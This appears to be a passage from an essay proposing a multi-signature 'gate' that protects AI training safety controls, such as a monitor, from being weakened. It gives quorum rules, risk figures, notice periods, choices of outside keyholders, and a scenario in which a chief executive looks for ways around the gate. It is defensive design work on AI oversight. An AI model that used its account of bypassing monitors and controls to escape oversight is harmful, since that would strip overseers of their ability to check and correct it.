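| Risk if the chief executive controls both safety employees | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| Risk if she controls all five insiders | 100% | 9.75% |

These probabilities are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often an AI company's keyholders lose keys or give in to pressure, and the 5% figure could be ten times too high or too low. The second row is also the least realistic, since keyholders at one company have the same boss, the same friends and the same interest in the share price.

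Comparing the columns is more useful than looking at any single figure. If the keyholders were independent, the choice of rule would hardly matter, because both risks would be tiny. The rules differ greatly when one person has influence over several keyholders, which is the situation the gate is designed for. The independence audit described earlier therefore probably matters more than raising the threshold by one.

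The 9.75% in the last row is the chance that at least one of the two outsiders gives in. This is higher than the 5% risk with a single outsider because the chief executive needs to persuade only one of the two. The design includes a second outsider in case the first is ill or on holiday. Requiring both outsiders to sign would cut the risk to 0.25%, but a quorum would then be available only 89% of the time.

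The outside organisations can improve that figure. If each lets any two of three named employees together use its key, and each employee is available 95% of the time, the organisation is available 99.3% of the time. The figure when both outside organisations are required then becomes 97.6%. The company would also have to check that those employees don't all depend on one person.

### Why the quorum should guard the control and not the job

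Whether 98.8% availability is enough depends on what the company needs the quorum for. If 250 jobs a year need a quorum's approval, no quorum will be available for about three of them. If each idle day costs about $55 million, the figure given earlier, the chief executive would soon have a good argument for abolishing the gate.

The alternative is to require the quorum only for weakening a control. The gate then starts jobs of any size that comply with the current signed policy, without waiting for keyholders. If the company asks to loosen the policy six times a year, it will fail to reach a quorum about once every fourteen years. When that happens, the monitor stays on and the cluster keeps working.

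This design differs from the policy sketched earlier, which also required a quorum to approve the largest runs. A company could keep that requirement for a handful of runs a year if it can tolerate the occasional delay. But the more often people have to sign for ordinary work to continue, the more pressure they are under to sign. The design also differs from the chip proposals in which rules expire and the hardware locks until keyholders renew them. Here, only exceptions to the controls expire.

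An absent keyholder can still delay work under this arrangement. A faulty monitor that halts good jobs stops work, and fixing it counts as a change to the control. Because software generally cannot determine whether a new version of a monitor is stricter than the old one, the gate needs a short list of changes that are certain to tighten the control: pausing a job, lowering a compute limit, and removing a data source. It should treat every other change as a possible weakening, including genuine bug fixes.

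### The rules for each kind of action

| Action | Signatures needed | Takes effect | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training job | Any one keyholder | At once | After 72 hours |
| Extend a pause or tighten a rule | Two keyholders from different groups | At once | After 30 days, unless a mixed-rule quorum adopts it |
| Weaken a control | Mixed rule | After 14 days' notice | When a later change replaces it |
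| Change the gate's code or the list of keyholders | Mixed rule | After 30 days' notice | When a later change replaces it |
| Grant an emergency exception | Mixed rule, with both outsiders signing | At once | After 72 hours |

*Pausing and tightening.* One signature is enough to pause because a worried safety employee may have no time to find allies, but this also makes pausing easy to abuse. If each of seven keyholders has a 5% chance of being malicious or captured, there is a 30% chance that at least one is, but only a 4% chance that at least two are. A longer pause therefore needs a second signature from another group. The gate should also stop one keyholder from pausing the same job again every 72 hours. Pauses should not affect models that already serve customers, or keyholders will be afraid to pause anything.

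A tightened rule lapses after 30 days, and the gate returns to the last policy a quorum approved. Otherwise two keyholders could impose a restriction that takes four to remove, and people might hesitate to tighten anything because a mistake would be so hard to undo. The return doesn't count as a weakening, because a full quorum has already accepted the old policy.

*Delay with notice.* Once a quorum has signed a request to weaken the controls, the gate posts it to an outside log and alerts all seven keyholders. If either outsider files a signed objection within 14 days, the change needs both outsiders' signatures. If the chief executive controls all five insiders and an honest outsider always objects, her chance of success falls from 9.75% to 0.25%. If an honest outsider notices only half the time, her chance is 5%.

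The chief executive's staff might try to stop an objection from reaching the gate. At the end of the 14 days, the gate should therefore require a fresh statement, signed by the operator of the log, that the request has been public for the full period and nobody has objected, rather than treat the lack of an objection as consent. Blocking the messages would then only prolong the delay.

The emergency exception is for cases where the 14-day notice period is too long, such as when a faulty monitor is delaying the repaired version of a model that is already causing harm. Unlike ordinary break-glass access, the exception requires five signatures in place of the notice period, and the gate automatically switches the control back on after 72 hours.

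A company can still train a good deal in 72 hours, so any checkpoint saved during an exception should be marked in its signed record. The gate should block new jobs from starting from that checkpoint, and staff from deploying it widely, until a quorum has reviewed it under the normal rule. However, the quorum that grants the exception can name one repaired checkpoint for immediate use. Exceptions should never cover the gate's code or the list of keyholders, because changing either could make the exception permanent.

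The remaining problem is a security hole in the gate itself, because thirty days is a long time to leave it open. The keyholders could pause the affected jobs in the meantime. That would be expensive, but a chief executive who wanted to disable the controls would look for a quick way to replace the gate's code.

The IACR's members learned of the lost key only after they had voted. A company can find out sooner by having every keyholder sign a harmless test request each month. If keys go missing at a rate of 5% a year and the company replaces them promptly, the chance that a given key is missing at any moment never exceeds about 0.4%. Counting only lost keys, the chance that no quorum exists is then less than 0.01%, compared with about 1.2% if the company checks once a year.

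Once or twice a year, the keyholders should also practise the rarer procedures: replacing a lost key, pausing a real job, and granting an emergency exception at a weekend. They might find that the second outsider's only signing device is in a locked office until Monday, or that nobody at the company remembers how to restart a paused job.

If both outsiders resign at once, no quorum can appoint their successors. Each should name a reserve in advance, whose key starts working 30 days after the outsider leaves. The controls stay in force in the meantime, but any outdated signature algorithm also stays in use, so the company cannot leave the seats empty for long.

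### Who could be the outsiders?

The obvious candidates to hold key shares are the auditors that AI companies have just promised to hire. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord also says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

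In December the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It would make sense to choose the three directors with keys from that committee, since it will already receive the auditors' findings.

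None of the four layers gives an auditor a veto over training, so giving an auditor a key would go well beyond the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also fails to define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. She also warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. The same concern applies to an auditor who holds a key, because an auditor who has signed the removal of a monitor is badly placed to report later that the company's monitoring is too weak. The company should give the key to one firm and the audit to another.

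Recent agreements with evaluators show how much access an outsider might get. In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. The six METR employees use equipment and workspace supplied by Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is convenient for reading the company's code, but a keyholder should never sign on a machine the company administers. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees typically press the buttons they are told to press, on devices someone else has given them, and they doubt that such trustees protect anything.

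METR's right to speak is also limited. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's assessment of how fast AI is speeding up the company's research, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. An outside keyholder could use similar terms. She might publish that she had refused a request to weaken a control, and when, without describing the control.

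OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman pledged. Four months may suit a pilot study, but a keyholder needs a term of years because a chief executive could wait out a shorter one.

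Some critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, has about 35 employees, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Giving METR a key would partly meet that last objection, because the gate would keep accepting METR's signature until a quorum that included an outsider changed the list, but it would not address the social ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for their links to the effective altruism movement, so a company might do well to choose two outsiders from different circles.

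Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. That may produce good evaluators, but a firm with so much at stake with one client would be an awkward choice to hold a key meant to let its holder refuse that client. A company could reduce the problem by paying an outside holder's fees for the whole term in advance.

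A public body, such as a government's AI safety institute, needs no fee, and the company cannot dismiss it. But the government may be the party that wants the control removed, as when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic over its safeguards. If a public body held one of the two outside keys and the company's insiders gave in to the government, their signatures together would meet the quorum for weakening the control. It seems better to let a public body pause jobs and file objections, but not to count its signature towards that quorum.

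A cloud provider is in a similar position. It owns the machines, so it could host the gate where the company's administrators cannot reach it. However, it earns more when the chips are busy, and it may also be a large investor in the company, as Microsoft was in OpenAI. Such a provider would be hard to count as an outsider under the mixed rule. It could host the hardware while two unrelated organisations, perhaps a nonprofit evaluator and a professional audit firm, hold the keys.

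### The chief executive gives the order

The company from the first example, where a monitor keeps raising false alarms and a training job is three weeks late, has now adopted the design above.

1. Monday 1 March. The chief executive tells the head of infrastructure to launch the job without the monitor. The gate compares the job with the signed policy and rejects it. No keyholder has had to do anything.
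2. Tuesday. Her staff draft a policy change under which the monitor records alarms but no longer halts the job. They describe it as a fix for false alarms. The change is not on the list of tightenings, so the gate treats it as a weakening, and the keyholders' devices show the old and new settings side by side.
3. Wednesday. Two directors sign because they trust her. A safety employee signs because he is worried about his job. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the third director could now complete the quorum. Under the mixed rule, the fourth signature has to come from an outsider.
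4. Thursday. The first outsider asks for the alarm records and finds that one badly written test caused nearly all the false alarms. She refuses to sign, but offers to approve a version that corrects the test and still halts the job.
5. Friday 5 March. The chief executive goes to the second outsider instead and complains that the first is slow. He signs. The gate posts the request, which can take effect on 19 March at the earliest.
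6. Monday 8 March. The first outsider reads the alert and files an objection. The change now needs her signature too, and without it the monitor stays on.

An executive acting in good faith would probably have stopped at the fourth step, because the corrected test solves her problem. But the correction still has to wait out the 14-day notice period. The whole cluster costs $55 million a day, so if false alarms waste a tenth of its time, the delay costs about $77 million. She will mention that figure, and the keyholders should have decided beforehand whether the notice period is worth the cost.

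A determined executive can also dismiss the safety employees, but their successors' keys don't work until a quorum approves them and 30 days pass. The emergency exception requires both outsiders, so she cannot use it alone. She can order an administrator to remove the gate, but if the weights are encrypted as described earlier, the training job cannot read them. She can still rent other machines and train a new model from scratch, which the design makes slow and expensive but does not prevent.

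The chief executive's best move within the rules is to remove the first outsider. She already has the support of two directors, a safety employee and the second outsider, and those four votes are enough to replace a keyholder. The rules can't let the first outsider block her own removal by objecting, because the company would then be unable to remove an outsider who was negligent or demanded a higher fee. The removal takes effect after 30 days. If the chief executive chooses the successor, the request to weaken the monitor can go through 14 days later, a little over six weeks after the process began.

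The company can block this route by giving the empty seat to someone else, such as the reserve the departing outsider named in advance. The chief executive would then gain nothing by dismissing the outsider unless the reserve was easier to persuade.
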